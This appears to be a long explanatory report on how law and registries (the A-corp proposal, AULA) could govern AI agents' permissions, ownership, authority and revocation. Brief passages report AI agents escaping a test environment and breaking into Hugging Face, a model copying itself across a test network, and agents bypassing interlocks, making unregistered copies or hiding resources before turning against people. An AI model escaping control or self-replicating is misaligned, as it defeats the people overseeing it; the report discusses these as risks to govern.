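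Another weakness of selection is that it removes companies that run out of money, not necessarily those that do harm. If all the agents in a company shared the goal of committing fraud, the company would be perfectly consistent and could survive as long as the fraud paid. Selection also takes time, and customers and strangers bear some of the losses while badly run companies fail. It does not protect against a single disaster that a company causes before it fails.

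A failed manager might also start again under a new name. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this. That seems plausible for small frauds, but an agent that expects to steal millions could easily afford another registration.

The A-corp proposal addresses the fear that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to turn against people. An A-corp would keep its resources where courts could see and seize them. It would also give the AI a lawful way to pursue its goals, which would make breaking the law less attractive. Other A-corps that benefited from orderly trade would have a reason to help stop an AI that turned against people. But an AI that planned to break the law would have a strong reason to move its resources out of the company first.

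The law professor Lynn LoPucki instead favours banning companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mainly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worries that such companies would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of access to things agents need, such as American customers or computing power.

Their article reports no test of a working A-corp. It links to an online simulation in which readers can watch AI models respond to changing legal penalties. Those responses are some evidence for the incentive step, but they do not show that many agents would organise themselves into a company with consistent goals.

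Birch could grant permission to an A-corp even if the argument about incentives and selection were wrong. The company would still have a lasting name, property that Birch could claim, and owners whom Birch could identify. Birch would lose only the assurance that the threat of a lawsuit would make the company's agents more careful.

### Agents without an owner

Suppose Ash closes in June but has paid for its servers until December. The agent still renews its token and reserves more packing tape every night. Nobody at Ash answers Birch's emails or pays Birch's invoices.

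Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes three ways an AI could become untraceable. Its owner might lose track of it when nothing in the software identifies that owner. An agent might create another agent without recording the new agent's origin. Or someone might build an untraceable agent to avoid taxes or liability, and have it pay its own bills with anonymous digital currency.

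Giving the permission to a separate company would not entirely solve the problem, because the company can lose its owners too. Under a model law for limited liability companies in the United States, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Fagan notes that this rule is not mandatory, and New York's version lets a company's founding agreement set a different period. It is uncertain whether a company run entirely by software could lawfully continue for years after its last member left.

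When someone can trace an agent, Fagan would usually assign it by accession, the rule that whoever owns a thing also owns new things closely connected to it, such as a cow's calf. If Ash's agent created another agent without instructions, Ash would own the new agent. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own such an agent. Fagan replies that companies would invest less in useful agents if they could not keep what those agents produced.

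Fagan would assign ownership of an untraceable agent according to where its software runs. If it runs on servers that only one firm uses, that firm would own it. If it runs on a cloud service, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule under which a hunter owns a wild animal after catching it. The first party to gain decrypted access to the agent and take control of it would become its owner. The cloud company would have no special claim, because it only rents out the computers and has no particular reason to improve the agent.

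The new owner would also take on responsibility for the agent's taxes and any harm it caused. If those costs were greater than the agent's value, nobody would want it, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities could offer a bounty.

A first-possession rule, which gives an abandoned agent to whoever takes it first, would be dangerous if permissions came with the software. A stranger who took over Ash's abandoned agent would also get a working credential for Birch's database. Birch chose to trust Ash, so Birch's record should state that a new owner needs a new grant. First possession might also encourage people to break into agents whose owners were only slow to reply. Property law often gives an owner some time to reclaim a lost wallet or an escaped animal, and a similar waiting period would make sense for software.

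Birch can act before the law decides who owns the agent. It could ask Ash to confirm the permission every three months and suspend it if Ash didn't answer within two weeks. Suspending it first would give Ash, or whoever was winding up its business, time to respond before Birch revoked the permission permanently. The confirmation should come from a named person, because an agent that can place orders can probably also reply to a confirmation email.

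## When does a recorded grant or revocation bind people who never saw it?

Suppose that while Ash's agent is running, Cedar buys Birch's stock database and the stock Birch owns. That night the agent tries to reserve 40 units, and Cedar, which has never heard of the agent, blocks it. Whether Ash can object depends on what kind of right Birch gave, and on what Cedar knew or should have known when it bought.

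### Licences and easements

Land law offers two models. A licence is permission to use someone's land. The owner can usually withdraw it at will, and according to Lumen Learning's online law course, the holder can't pass it on. An easement is an interest in the land itself, so the owner normally can't cancel it alone, and it can bind whoever buys the land next.

Birch gave its permission "until further notice", so it looks like a licence. If it is one, Cedar can refuse the agent from the day of the sale, and Ash has no claim against Cedar.

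USLegal's *What is the Difference Between a License and an Easement?* explains that an owner can lose the power to withdraw a licence only when the holder has invested substantial money or labour in the reasonable belief that the licence would continue. If Birch had promised Ash years of access, and Ash had spent $200,000 rebuilding its ordering system around that access, a court might stop Birch from cutting the agent off. Birch's software would still carry out the revocation, even if it were unlawful.

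An "easement appurtenant" attaches to the neighbouring property it benefits and passes to whoever buys that property. An "easement in gross" belongs to a named holder, who need not own any land nearby. Schorr Law, a law firm, gives the example of a utility company's right to maintain its equipment.

Suppose Ash sells its entries in the database to another firm. If the right to reserve Birch's stock is attached to those entries, the buyer gets it. If Ash holds the right personally, Ash keeps it and may or may not be able to sell it separately. In *The Easement in Gross Revisited*, Hegi found that courts and legislatures varied in how they treated the transfer of easements held personally, and that a separate doctrine governed dividing them. Hegi recommends looking at what the parties intended instead of at the label.

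Naming Ash as the holder of the right avoids the same problem when the agent is replaced. If the agent held the right, the right would have to be transferred to each new version, which the law might not allow, and divided if there were a second copy.

In many US states, a landowner can't move an easement, such as a path across their land, without the user's consent, even if the new path is just as good and the landowner pays for it. *Easements and Change* (Lovett, 2022) reports that at least half the states now let owners move an easement without consent in some circumstances. Under a model law from 2020, which Nebraska and Utah have adopted, the owner can ask a court to approve a move that doesn't materially reduce the easement's usefulness. If courts ever recognised easements for API access, a similar rule would let Birch replace an old API with one that did the same job.

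### What a buyer should have known

In most US states, a buyer who pays real value for property and has no notice of an earlier claim can sometimes take the property free of that claim, even if it is an easement. Kochan's *Dealing with Dirty Deeds* describes the kinds of notice that would prevent this.

Cedar has actual notice if it read the grant or someone told it about the agent. It has constructive notice if the law treats it as knowing, whether or not it does. The law usually does this because the grant was in the public records, where a buyer is supposed to look.

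Warning signs can have the same effect. Suppose Cedar's staff look through the database before buying it and find that an account they don't recognise reserved 40 boxes last night. A careful buyer would ask whose account it is. If Cedar doesn't ask, a court may treat it as knowing what it would have found out. An agent that works every night leaves many such signs, so a buyer of Birch's database would often struggle to claim ignorance.

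In *Neslin v. Wells* (1881), the US Supreme Court explained why public records bind buyers who never read them. If buyers could escape the effect of a record by not looking at it, the ignorance that the records were meant to prevent would become universal.

The rule is fair only if buyers can inspect the records, and Weisbord and Sterk (2022) point out in *The Commodification of Public Land Records* that constructive notice works only when the public can do so. Kochan adds that buyers sometimes don't have notice of a document until the records office has indexed it well enough for a careful search to find it.

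These conditions conflict with keeping permissions private by publishing only hashes. If Birch does this in its transparency log, Cedar can see that Birch added something on Monday but can't learn that Ash's agent may reserve 100 units. At most, the entry gives Cedar a reason to ask Birch about it. Birch could fix this by showing the full records to any serious buyer before a sale.

### Three rules for competing claims

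Under the old common law, the earlier claim won, even against a buyer who could not have discovered it. Every US state now has a recording statute that changes this. There are three main types:

- Under a **race** statute, whoever records first wins, even if they knew about the other claim. North Carolina has a statute of this type.
- Under a **notice** statute, a later buyer wins if they had no notice of the earlier claim when they bought. Kansas is an example.
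- Under a **race-notice** statute, a later buyer wins only if they had no notice and also recorded first. California is an example.

Kochan reports that very few states have race statutes and that the rest are split about evenly between the other two types. Stewart's *Underwriting Manual* (2005), a guide for title insurers, lists a fourth type, which protects the first buyer if they record within a set period.

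These statutes cover interests in land. Applying them to Birch's database is only an analogy, and it assumes that Birch meant to give Ash a lasting right like an easement. Suppose the following happens:

1. On Monday, Birch grants Ash the right to reserve up to 100 units.
2. On Tuesday, Birch sells the database to Cedar, which pays a fair price and has no notice of the grant.
3. On Wednesday, Ash records the grant.
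4. On Thursday, Cedar records the sale.

Ash wins under a race rule because it recorded first. It also wins under a race-notice rule, which would protect Cedar only if Cedar had both lacked notice and recorded first. Cedar wins under a notice rule because it had no way of knowing about the grant on Tuesday, and Ash's recording on Wednesday doesn't change that.

Small changes to the facts change the result. In the table, "Ash" means Cedar has to honour the grant, and "Cedar" means it doesn't have to.

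| Facts | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Ash | Cedar | Ash |
| Ash records on Monday, before the sale | Ash | Ash | Ash |
| Cedar learns of the grant before buying | Ash | Ash | Ash |
| Cedar records on Tuesday | Cedar | Cedar | Cedar |
| Cedar learns of the grant before buying and records on Tuesday | Cedar | Ash | Ash |

The last row shows why many lawyers find race statutes unfair. Cedar knew that Ash had the right and defeated it by recording first. But a race rule would be easy to automate, because software only has to compare two timestamps. The other rules depend on what Cedar knew, which could be hard to establish when a company's agents read its documents. If Cedar's software downloaded Birch's list of permissions but no employee opened it, a court would have to decide whether Cedar had actual notice.

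Prompt recording protects Ash under all three rules. Kochan proposes an online system where land buyers could post their claims as soon as a sale was complete, giving later buyers a reason to ask questions before the official record was ready, and suggests controls because people might abuse it. If Birch's reservation service rejected unlogged permissions, Ash would have to record the grant on Monday before the agent could use it.

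An unrecorded deed still binds the two parties who made it, so even if Ash lost to Cedar, Ash could sue Birch for selling the database without protecting Ash's right.

### Can such rights attach to things other than land?

A landowner can attach a restriction or a right of way to land so that it binds every later owner. These rights are called servitudes, and easements are one type. Courts have mostly refused to allow servitudes on goods, which is another problem with the analogy. If Birch sold a pallet of tape on the condition that nobody resell it below a certain price, the condition would traditionally bind the first buyer but not the next one.

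Klerman and Bechtold argue in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* that the law should be more willing to enforce such terms. The traditional worry is that later buyers can't find out about them. Klerman and Bechtold reply that registries already exist for ships, vehicles and patents, and that a tag such as a QR code or radio chip could link an ordinary object to a similar record.

A review by Kochan in Jotwell, an online journal, describes how the system would work. A restriction would be enforceable only if its owner registered it and kept their contact details up to date, so that a later buyer could offer to pay for its removal. Registration fees would discourage trivial restrictions, and renewal fees would remove those that nobody still valued. Kochan also sees benefits for buyers. If a painting carries a rule against removing it from the frame the artist chose, its owner can credibly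 promise that the frame is original, and may sell the painting for more.

The main objection is the cost of checking. Buyers have to check every item that might carry a restriction, including the many that don't. If a check costs five cents and one item in a thousand has a restriction, buyers spend $50 on checks for each restriction they find. Competition doesn't correct this, because a seller who adds a restriction may have to lower that item's price but doesn't pay for checks on everyone else's items. Klerman and Bechtold therefore treat the fees as a tax on the costs that a restriction imposes on other people. In this example, the right fee would be about $50.

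In *Contract-Wrapped Property*, D'Onfro (2024) opposes servitudes on goods because they impose these information costs, harm competition, and can lead people to waste usable goods. D'Onfro shows that companies already create them through contract law, without a registry. Tamko, which makes roofing shingles, prints terms on its packaging that are supposed to bind the building's owner and even some later buyers. The terms say that a homeowner who disagrees should return the unopened packages, although the shingles may already be on the roof. Courts have often enforced the terms because lawyers on both sides argued contract law and did not raise property law.

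The two positions are closer than they appear. Fees can limit restrictions only if courts refuse to enforce unregistered ones, but courts that enforce Tamko's terms are enforcing unregistered restrictions. D'Onfro would prefer courts to reject servitudes on goods altogether, but as a second choice would apply rules like those for land, which are stricter than ordinary contract law.

A shared database is in some ways more like land than like a box of shingles. It is valuable and rarely changes hands, and Cedar will probably spend weeks examining it before buying, so searching a register of permissions would add little work. But a customer who buys one roll of tape from Birch's warehouse shouldn't have to search for other people's rights over it.

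Finding a permission is also easier than understanding it. Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues argue in *Property Without Law* that public ledgers make rights much easier to verify, but that automated contracts don't make those rights easier to understand. If Birch has negotiated different terms for 400 agents, Cedar could download all 400 records in a second and still need a lawyer to spend a month interpreting them. Cedar might then have to buy out the holders one at a time before it could redesign the service, and any of them could refuse. Limiting lasting permissions to a few standard forms would reduce both problems.

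### When Ash revokes its agent without telling Birch

Birch's permission lets the agent use the database, but the agent also needs Ash's authority to place orders that Ash has to pay for. Ash can end that authority without telling Birch, who may then rely on an agent that no longer has it.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, separates two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what its principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that it may act for the principal. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

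Higgins gives an example in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a table and writes to tell the auctioneers. The collector later cancels the instruction but tells only the friend, who bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay because nobody told the auctioneers about the cancellation.

The English case usually cited for this is *Drew v. Nunn* (1879). Nunn had led Drew to believe that Nunn's wife could buy goods on her husband's credit. Nunn later became insane. While he was in a mental home, his wife ordered boots and shoes from Drew, who did not know about his condition. When Nunn recovered, Drew sued him for the price and won.

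The three appeal judges agreed on the result but gave different reasons. Brett thought the wife's authority had ended, but that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one whose statement caused it. Cotton thought Nunn was liable until Drew had notice, whether or not the authority had ended. Bramwell thought the authority had not ended. The case concerned illness rather than deliberate revocation, so section 3.11 is a clearer guide to Ash's position.

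Suppose Ash told Birch in January that the purchasing agent could order on Ash's behalf, and Ash has paid every bill since. On a Friday in November, Ash withdraws the agent's authority in its own systems but doesn't tell Birch or cancel the agent's credential. Ash also forgets to stop one copy of the agent, which orders 40 units from Birch on Saturday. Birch has no reason to doubt the order, so Ash probably has to pay for it.

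The result would be different if Ash had emailed Birch on Friday, because Birch would then have known. It might also be different if the agent had ordered 5,000 units, since Birch could hardly have believed that Ash had approved fifty times the usual limit. If Birch's service had already received a message that Ash had cancelled the credential, Birch could not reasonably have ignored it just because no employee had read it.

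A valid credential can itself create the appearance of authority. *LEGO* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning by AI models, uses a test case from Chinese law that resembles a leftover token. A salesperson named Zhang left a company but kept blank contracts with its official seal. The next day, Zhang used one to make a deal with a buyer who checked the seal but did not ask for proof of employment. The benchmark's answer is that the contract binds the company because the buyer had reason to believe Zhang still worked there. The answer might have been different if the company had told the buyer that Zhang had left.

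This rule puts the burden on the party best able to prevent the mistake. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the principal has to manage the appearance of authority, which shifts risk away from outsiders. Ash knows that it has revoked the agent's permission and whom the agent usually deals with, while Birch would have to ask before every order.

These rules fit software awkwardly because the Restatement defines an agent as a person, but that probably won't help Ash. The definition of apparent authority also covers an "other actor", and a separate rule makes people liable if they carelessly let someone believe that an actor represents them and that person is harmed by relying on that belief. Courts may also treat the software as Ash's tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that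 its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Birch loses one protection it would have with a human agent. Under an English rule from 1857, anyone who claims to act for someone else promises that they have the authority, and can be liable even if they honestly believed they had it. In *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), a firm of solicitors had to pay the other side's costs because their client had become insane without their knowledge. Ash's AI agent has no money and Birch can't sue it, so if Ash isn't liable, Birch may have nobody to claim from.

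Some authority is also difficult to revoke. If Ash borrows money and gives the lender's agent power to sell Ash's stock after a missed payment, Ash normally can't cancel that power while the debt remains. The Restatement treats the power as security for the lender rather than ordinary agency. A registry that let any grantor revoke any permission would wrongly let Ash cancel it, so the "revoker" field in a permission record should show when the lender's consent is needed.

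### What a technical record can do without legal backing

Arbel and colleagues argue that a public registry would remove much of the guesswork about an agent's authority. Birch could check that a key belonged to Ash's agent and that an order was within the agent's limit, without needing to know what Ash had told the agent in private. An order over the limit would fail, as a credit card payment over the cardholder's limit does.

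Even without a statute or contract behind it, a recorded grant or revocation is evidence of who granted or revoked a permission and when, and it gives actual notice to anyone who reads it. If the reservation service checks the record before each request, the record also controls what the agent can do there.

A log can't settle the dispute between Ash and Cedar. It can show that Birch's grant came before the sale, but not whether it should take priority. Bechtold and colleagues describe property law as a tie-breaker between incompatible contracts. If someone sells the same right twice, the law decides which buyer gets it, and the other gets money at best. In practice, Cedar controls the server after Tuesday and can shut the agent out by changing a setting.

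Birch and Ash could try to solve this with a chain of contracts. Birch would promise to require any buyer to honour the grant and to impose the same duty on the next buyer. But if Cedar resold the database without passing on the duty, the new owner would not be bound, and Ash could only claim damages from Cedar.

Software can pass on a term automatically, though people may find a way around it. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, offered artists a contract that collected a royalty each time someone resold a work. Within months of its launch in 2021, it was clear that a buyer could put the artwork's token inside a new token that lacked the royalty term and sell that one elsewhere. The software registered no sale because the original token had not moved. OpenSea ended the scheme in February 2024, partly because of this and partly because the market had shrunk and regulators had taken action.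 A newer type of token can block sales on marketplaces that don't charge royalties.

Cedar could use a similar trick by copying the stock records into a new database, sending customers there and leaving the old one running with Ash's permission intact. The log would still show an active grant, and the agent could still make reservations, but no warehouse worker would fill them.

A contract can give a record more force between the parties who sign it. Birch and Ash could agree that a revocation counts as notice to both one minute after it appears in the log. If Ash then revoked the agent on Friday, Birch could not charge Ash for Saturday's order on the grounds that nobody had checked the log. Blycha and colleagues include contractual notice in their registry proposal.

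Custom might eventually extend this to outsiders. The Utah law in *Neslin* set up a records office without saying what effect recording would have. The Supreme Court still held buyers to the records, partly because the legislature must have had some purpose in creating them, and partly because sensible buyers already searched them routinely. Only the second reason could apply to a private log. If most suppliers came to check a registry before accepting an agent's order, a supplier who didn't would find it harder to argue that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable.

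A custom of checking logs could change what counts as reasonable under the existing test in section 3.11. It would help less with Birch's grant to Ash, because Ash's right can bind Cedar only if the law recognises such a right over a database, and the custom wouldn't create one.

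## What public registries have been proposed, and how would they be enforced?

A government could make a permission or its revocation binding on outsiders by creating a public registry and giving its entries legal effect. A private log can't do this by itself. Two detailed designs appeared in 2026. Arbel and colleagues propose a registry of companies run by AIs, which they call A-corps. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register every agent separately, with contracts attached that software can check.

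### A registry of companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry that would record each A-corp's owners and the public keys its agents use. The keys are needed because an AI agent has no phone number or handwritten signature. A bank lending to an ordinary company can look it up in a state register, then phone its managers or ask for notarised documents.

If Ash were an A-corp, an order would work like this:

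1. Ash's managing AI gives the purchasing agent a key. The registry records what the key permits, such as buying packing supplies for up to $10,000 until 31 December.
2. The agent signs an order with its private key and sends it to Birch.
3. Birch gets the matching public key from the registry and checks the signature.
4. Birch compares the order with the recorded limits and rejects it if it exceeds them.

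The check should take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Web browsers already make similar checks billions of times a day to confirm that a website is genuine.

Birch would learn which company it was dealing with, but not necessarily who owned it. Investigators could get the owner's name through legal process, as they can with a card payment. Ash's spending limits would be public, though, so its competitors could read them.

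Arbel and colleagues see no need to run the registry on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that Ethereum uses. Blockchain systems are typically designed to work without a government and let users stay anonymous, while this registry is meant to let a government trace agents to known people. They are also often slow and harder to govern. The proposal does borrow from blockchains the idea that software can take the place of human managers, which Wyoming and Tennessee law already accepts by recognising organisations that software governs on a blockchain.

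Birch could use this registry to check what Ash's agent is allowed to do on Ash's behalf, but Cedar could not use it to find out what Birch had promised Ash, because its entries describe companies and their agents, not the resources those agents use.

### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some agents would register without any law, because suppliers want to know that someone will pay if a deal goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough:

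- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check a registry.
- An agent can lie about whom it works for or present false credentials.
- Sometimes both sides want secrecy, for example when they are laundering money.
- A business that doesn't check saves time and money, and can later say that it didn't know.

Under the A-corp proposal, any agent taking economically significant actions would eventually be legally required to act through a registered A-corp and show its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, much as banks have to identify their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm, unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone presenting false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. People buying things for themselves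 would face no new checks.

A business's duty to check does not help the pedestrian, who benefits only if the agent driving the car is registered and someone can trace it to an owner. Money launderers can ignore both the duty to check and the duty to register, so the threat of losing access to banks is more useful against them.

A narrower version of the law would cover only finance, health care, critical infrastructure and activities that put strangers at risk, such as driving. It would probably not cover Birch's packing tape.

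### Contracts that software checks

AULA, published by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, proposes a registry that would link every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Anyone could look up an agent's identifier to confirm that the registrar knows who is responsible for the agent, and to see whether the identifier has been revoked. The registrar would not publish the responsible party's name.

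The agent's permissions come from contracts and policies written in ordinary language, and some clauses are also written as rules for software. Ash's policy might let the agent spend up to $10,000, while Ash's contract with Birch sets the limit of 100 units. A component called the legal interlock checks each act against these rules before the agent carries it out. It can allow the act, refuse it, ask a person, or refer it to a server called the control plane, which keeps the full contracts and the agent's current status.

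Suppose the agent tries to reserve 40 units. Ash's interlock checks Ash's policy and the contract with Birch. The agent then shows Birch a signed credential, and Birch's interlock checks it and applies the same contract. Birch can use registry records it has already stored, so a registry failure would not stop trade.

Each interlock also signs a record of the contract version it used and the decision it reached. Software usually compares the two records after the reservation, so it can reveal a disagreement but not prevent one. For important acts, such as orders above a set amount, the contract can split the credential between the two interlocks so that neither firm can proceed alone.

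Some clauses can't become fixed rules. If the contract allows only "reasonable" quantities, it can name a person or an AI model to judge what is reasonable. Blycha and colleagues accept that the results depend on how well lawyers draft the rules, and that poorly drafted rules could cause more harm than they prevent. The interlock, like the revocation fences, can't stop an agent that bypasses it.

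AULA would register data as well as agents, which makes it more useful to Cedar. Birch's database could have its own entry, with Ash's licence attached. The public would see that a signed licence existed but not its terms, so Cedar would know to ask Birch for them before buying.

### Registering every copy

Under AULA, a copy of an agent needs its own registry entry before it first acts. The registry lists the copy as a child entry under the agent that created it, so the copy's actions can be traced to the same responsible person even after the copy is gone.

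The owner decides in advance how many copies an agent may make, whether those copies may make more, and which computers they may run on. The agent's interlock checks these rules before each copy starts, and it won't pass on requests from a copy without a registry entry. Making an unregistered copy is itself a reason to revoke the original agent.

A copy can never have more authority than its creator. To stop copies from multiplying an allowance, the owner also has to set a limit for the whole group. AULA provides for group limits but does not give an accounting rule as exact as Zhu and Wang's.

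Copies of an agent can also overwhelm the person who supervises them. If 50 copies each ask for approval ten times a day, that person must make 500 decisions a day. AULA therefore caps the number of requests from the group, and the interlock reduces the group's permissions or stops further copying when requests exceed the cap. An agent cannot approve a request from a copy it created.

This works only if new agents start through software that the interlock controls. Someone who downloads an openly available model and runs it on their own computer can make as many unregistered copies as they like.

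### Following one revocation

Suppose Ash's agent starts ordering the wrong things on Friday at 5 p.m., and Ash revokes it. Under AULA:

1. Ash's control plane ends the agent's authority and records the time.
2. It sends the revocation to the agent's interlock, which acknowledges it and refuses every further act.
3. Credentials derived from the agent's own become invalid, so its helpers and copies lose their authority too.
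4. The revocation reaches the interlocks of Birch and other counterparties, which then refuse the agent.
5. The public registry marks the agent as revoked.

Because the registry is updated last, a stranger who checks only the registry could briefly see a revoked agent as active. A counterparty that never receives the revocation message can keep accepting the agent's credential until the credential expires.

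That limit may be long. In a sample message from Blycha and colleagues, dated 11 September, an agent uses a credential that expires on 31 December. A counterparty that missed a revocation on 11 September could rely on the credential for another 111 days, unless its contract set a shorter limit on the age of status information. Ash and Birch would do better with credentials that expire after a few minutes.

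AULA also records when the agent actually stopped, so Ash can measure the delay. It doesn't automatically stop work that Birch has already accepted, such as a queued order for tape. The contract can specify who pays for the tape, but Birch's background program will still reserve it unless the program checks for revocations first.

### Notice, cure periods and smaller permissions

Ending an agent's actual authority does not end its apparent authority, so Ash may have to pay for orders that Birch accepts before it has notice of the revocation. AULA reduces this risk mainly by making Birch's interlock refuse such orders. If Birch overrides the refusal, it will struggle to argue that it reasonably trusted the credential. The contract can also state that a revocation counts as notice from the time it is recorded.

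The wording of that clause determines who bears the loss if a revocation message takes ten minutes to arrive and Birch accepts orders in the meantime. Birch bears it if notice starts when Ash records the revocation, and Ash bears it if notice starts when the message arrives. Neither version binds a supplier who hasn't signed the contract. Blycha and colleagues accept that only legislation could make a registry entry count as notice to non-signatories.

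The contract can also give Ash a cure period, which is time to fix a problem before it loses access. If Ash misses a payment, for example, Birch might have to give it five days to pay. The system would record the warning and wait five days before revoking access. A stolen key should be revoked immediately, because the thief could use it during a cure period. The contract therefore needs to state, for each reason for revocation, how long the cure period is or that there is none.

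When stopping an agent completely would cause serious losses, the control can narrow its permission instead. Birch might cut the limit from 100 units to 20, or let the agent read stock levels but not make reservations. AULA can do this automatically when an agent departs from its expected pattern of work, even before it breaks a rule.

The software could also cut Ash's limit by mistake. If Ash then can't fulfil a contract, it may owe its customer damages. Both firms therefore agree in advance how far the software can narrow a permission under their contract. The software can never widen a permission, and the responsible person can review and reverse its decisions.

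### Commercial interests and missing tests

Most of the people who designed AULA work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture and maintains its two protocols. Three of them also work for LexChip, which has applied for a related patent on a hardware version. Both companies could benefit if governments made this kind of registration compulsory. Anyone can implement the protocols, but the AULA paper grants no licence to the patents, so a government would need to settle the licensing terms before requiring businesses to use the system.

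Blycha and colleagues have published no results on whether AULA reduces harm or how much delay its checks add. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way at a supercomputing centre. Blycha and colleagues state that AULA would prevent some failures "by construction", but they describe such statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model. Arbel and colleagues have not tested their registry either.

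| | A-corp registry | AULA |
|---|---|---|
| What is public | The company, its keys and what each key permits | An entry for each agent, without names or contract terms |
| Who runs it | State governments or a federal body | A government, or an independent operator that it accredits |
| Whom it binds | Agents taking significant actions and businesses dealing with them, if a law requires it | Firms that sign the contracts, and others only if a law requires it |
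| What happens to a copy | It acts with a key or token from the company, which answers for its acts. | It needs its own entry and can have no more authority than its creator. |
| What happens to an unregistered agent | Businesses would have to refuse it or risk penalties. | Participating firms refuse it. |

### Agents that stay outside

The most dangerous agents may never use a registry. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that stores AI software, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. A duty to check customers' credentials would not have stopped them, because intruders don't present credentials.

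Arbel and colleagues reply that an unregistered agent would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer an A-corp they could sue over an unpaid bill. Blycha and colleagues argue that each firm that refuses unregistered agents leaves them with fewer places to get money, data and computers.

This reply is convincing for agents that buy what they need but not for those that steal it. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a test network in four of five trials. The experimenters had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. But an agent that can take over computers doesn't need to buy computing time, and Blycha and colleagues leave that problem to network security.

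An agent can also pretend to be a person. The A-corp proposal would add no new checks for people, so Ash's agent could avoid the checks on agents by logging in as Ash's buyer. Birch would need some way to tell people from software. Separate entrances for agents and tests for a live person might help, but the tests would inconvenience real customers.

### Registries with gaps

A registry that covers few agents has limited use. Suppose 30% of firms join AULA and firms deal with each other at random. Each member can refuse unregistered agents on its own, so 30% of firms would turn such an agent away. But comparing the two sides' records requires both firms to be members, which would be the case in only 9% of dealings (0.3 × 0.3).

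Blycha and colleagues therefore want registration to begin before unregistered agents become widespread. An agent that registers late also has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Blycha and colleagues also describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach to reward registration, which would have three levels. Owners who provide more information would receive legal protections, and those at the top level would post a bond that can pay for harm.

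Even a compulsory registry can have missing entries. Outsiders can use signatures to detect changes to an AULA record, but they can't prove that the registrar has published every record. The transparency logs have the same limit. Birch should therefore treat a missing entry as a reason to refuse an agent, never as evidence that nobody has restricted it.

The lighter A-corp law would start with a few high-risk industries, which makes missing entries easier to find. Banks, for example, already have regulators who can compare the registry with the agents using the banks' systems.

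### The power to shut an agent out

Compulsory registration would give the registrar great power over trade. If the registrar refused to list Ash's agent, Birch and every other supplier would have to turn the agent away. AULA's registrar would also refuse new registrations from anyone whose agent had been revoked, so one mistaken revocation could prevent Ash from registering a replacement.

Blycha and colleagues would require the registrar to be independent of every company that makes or uses AI agents. The registrar would owe a court or regulator duties to act independently, keep accurate records and protect confidential information. Because the record format is open, a government could replace the registry's software without losing the records.

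These safeguards work better against altered records than against refusals, because an agent that the registrar never lists has no record to check. A refused applicant needs written reasons and a quick appeal. The A-corp registry could build on existing state company registries, whose refusals applicants can usually challenge in court, but Arbel and colleagues don't describe an appeal procedure.

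In AULA, whoever runs the control plane may have more day-to-day power than the registrar, because the control plane holds each agent's current status and sends revocations. A firm can run its own control plane for its agents. If Birch's control plane also decided questions under the contract with Ash, Birch would be judging its own dispute. Blycha and colleagues would allow this only with the other party's agreement and a good reason. They have not settled whether the registrar must also be independent of the companies that run control planes.

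### Revocation by mistake

A system that can stop an agent and all its copies within seconds can also stop them by mistake. A false report that someone has stolen Ash's key could halt every order that depends on that key. AULA's cure periods and narrower permissions help with slower disputes, and its records would help Ash prove what happened. The contract can set the compensation in advance. But Blycha and colleagues leave the details of their reinstatement rule to a later paper, and the A-corp proposal has no process for contesting a revocation.

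Singapore's planned service for blocking dangerous websites is a possible model. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* (2026), the service is due in 2027 and will check suspected sites before blocking them. Affected people and organisations will be able to ask for reconsideration and then appeal.

Birch can't always finish checking first, because a stolen key may do its damage within minutes. It could suspend the agent immediately, investigate, and revoke the permission only if the report proves true. Suppose q is the probability that the agent is compromised, H is the loss if Birch leaves it running during the investigation, and C is the cost of stopping a sound agent. Suspension has the lower expected cost when

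qH > (1 − q)C

If q is 5%, H is $40,000 and C is $1,000, the left side is $2,000 and the right side is $950, so Birch should suspend the agent. If a slow appeal raises C to $10,000, the right side becomes $9,500 and Birch should leave the agent running. Fast reinstatement therefore protects Ash and lets Birch act on weaker evidence.

The 48-hour suspension that Birch and Ash could agree on as joint owners would suit these cases, as long as someone other than the person who ordered it makes the final decision. If a court later finds that Birch acted carelessly, Birch should pay for the lost orders, because an apology and a new credential would not restore them.

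### What governments have done so far

Singapore is the clearest example of a government building an agent registry, though so far only for its own agents. Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026) reports that GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing one for about 150,000 public officers. The registry will track who owns each agent and what the agent does. Related controls can stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders. Some officers were testing the wider system in June, and GovTech planned a broader launch later in the year.

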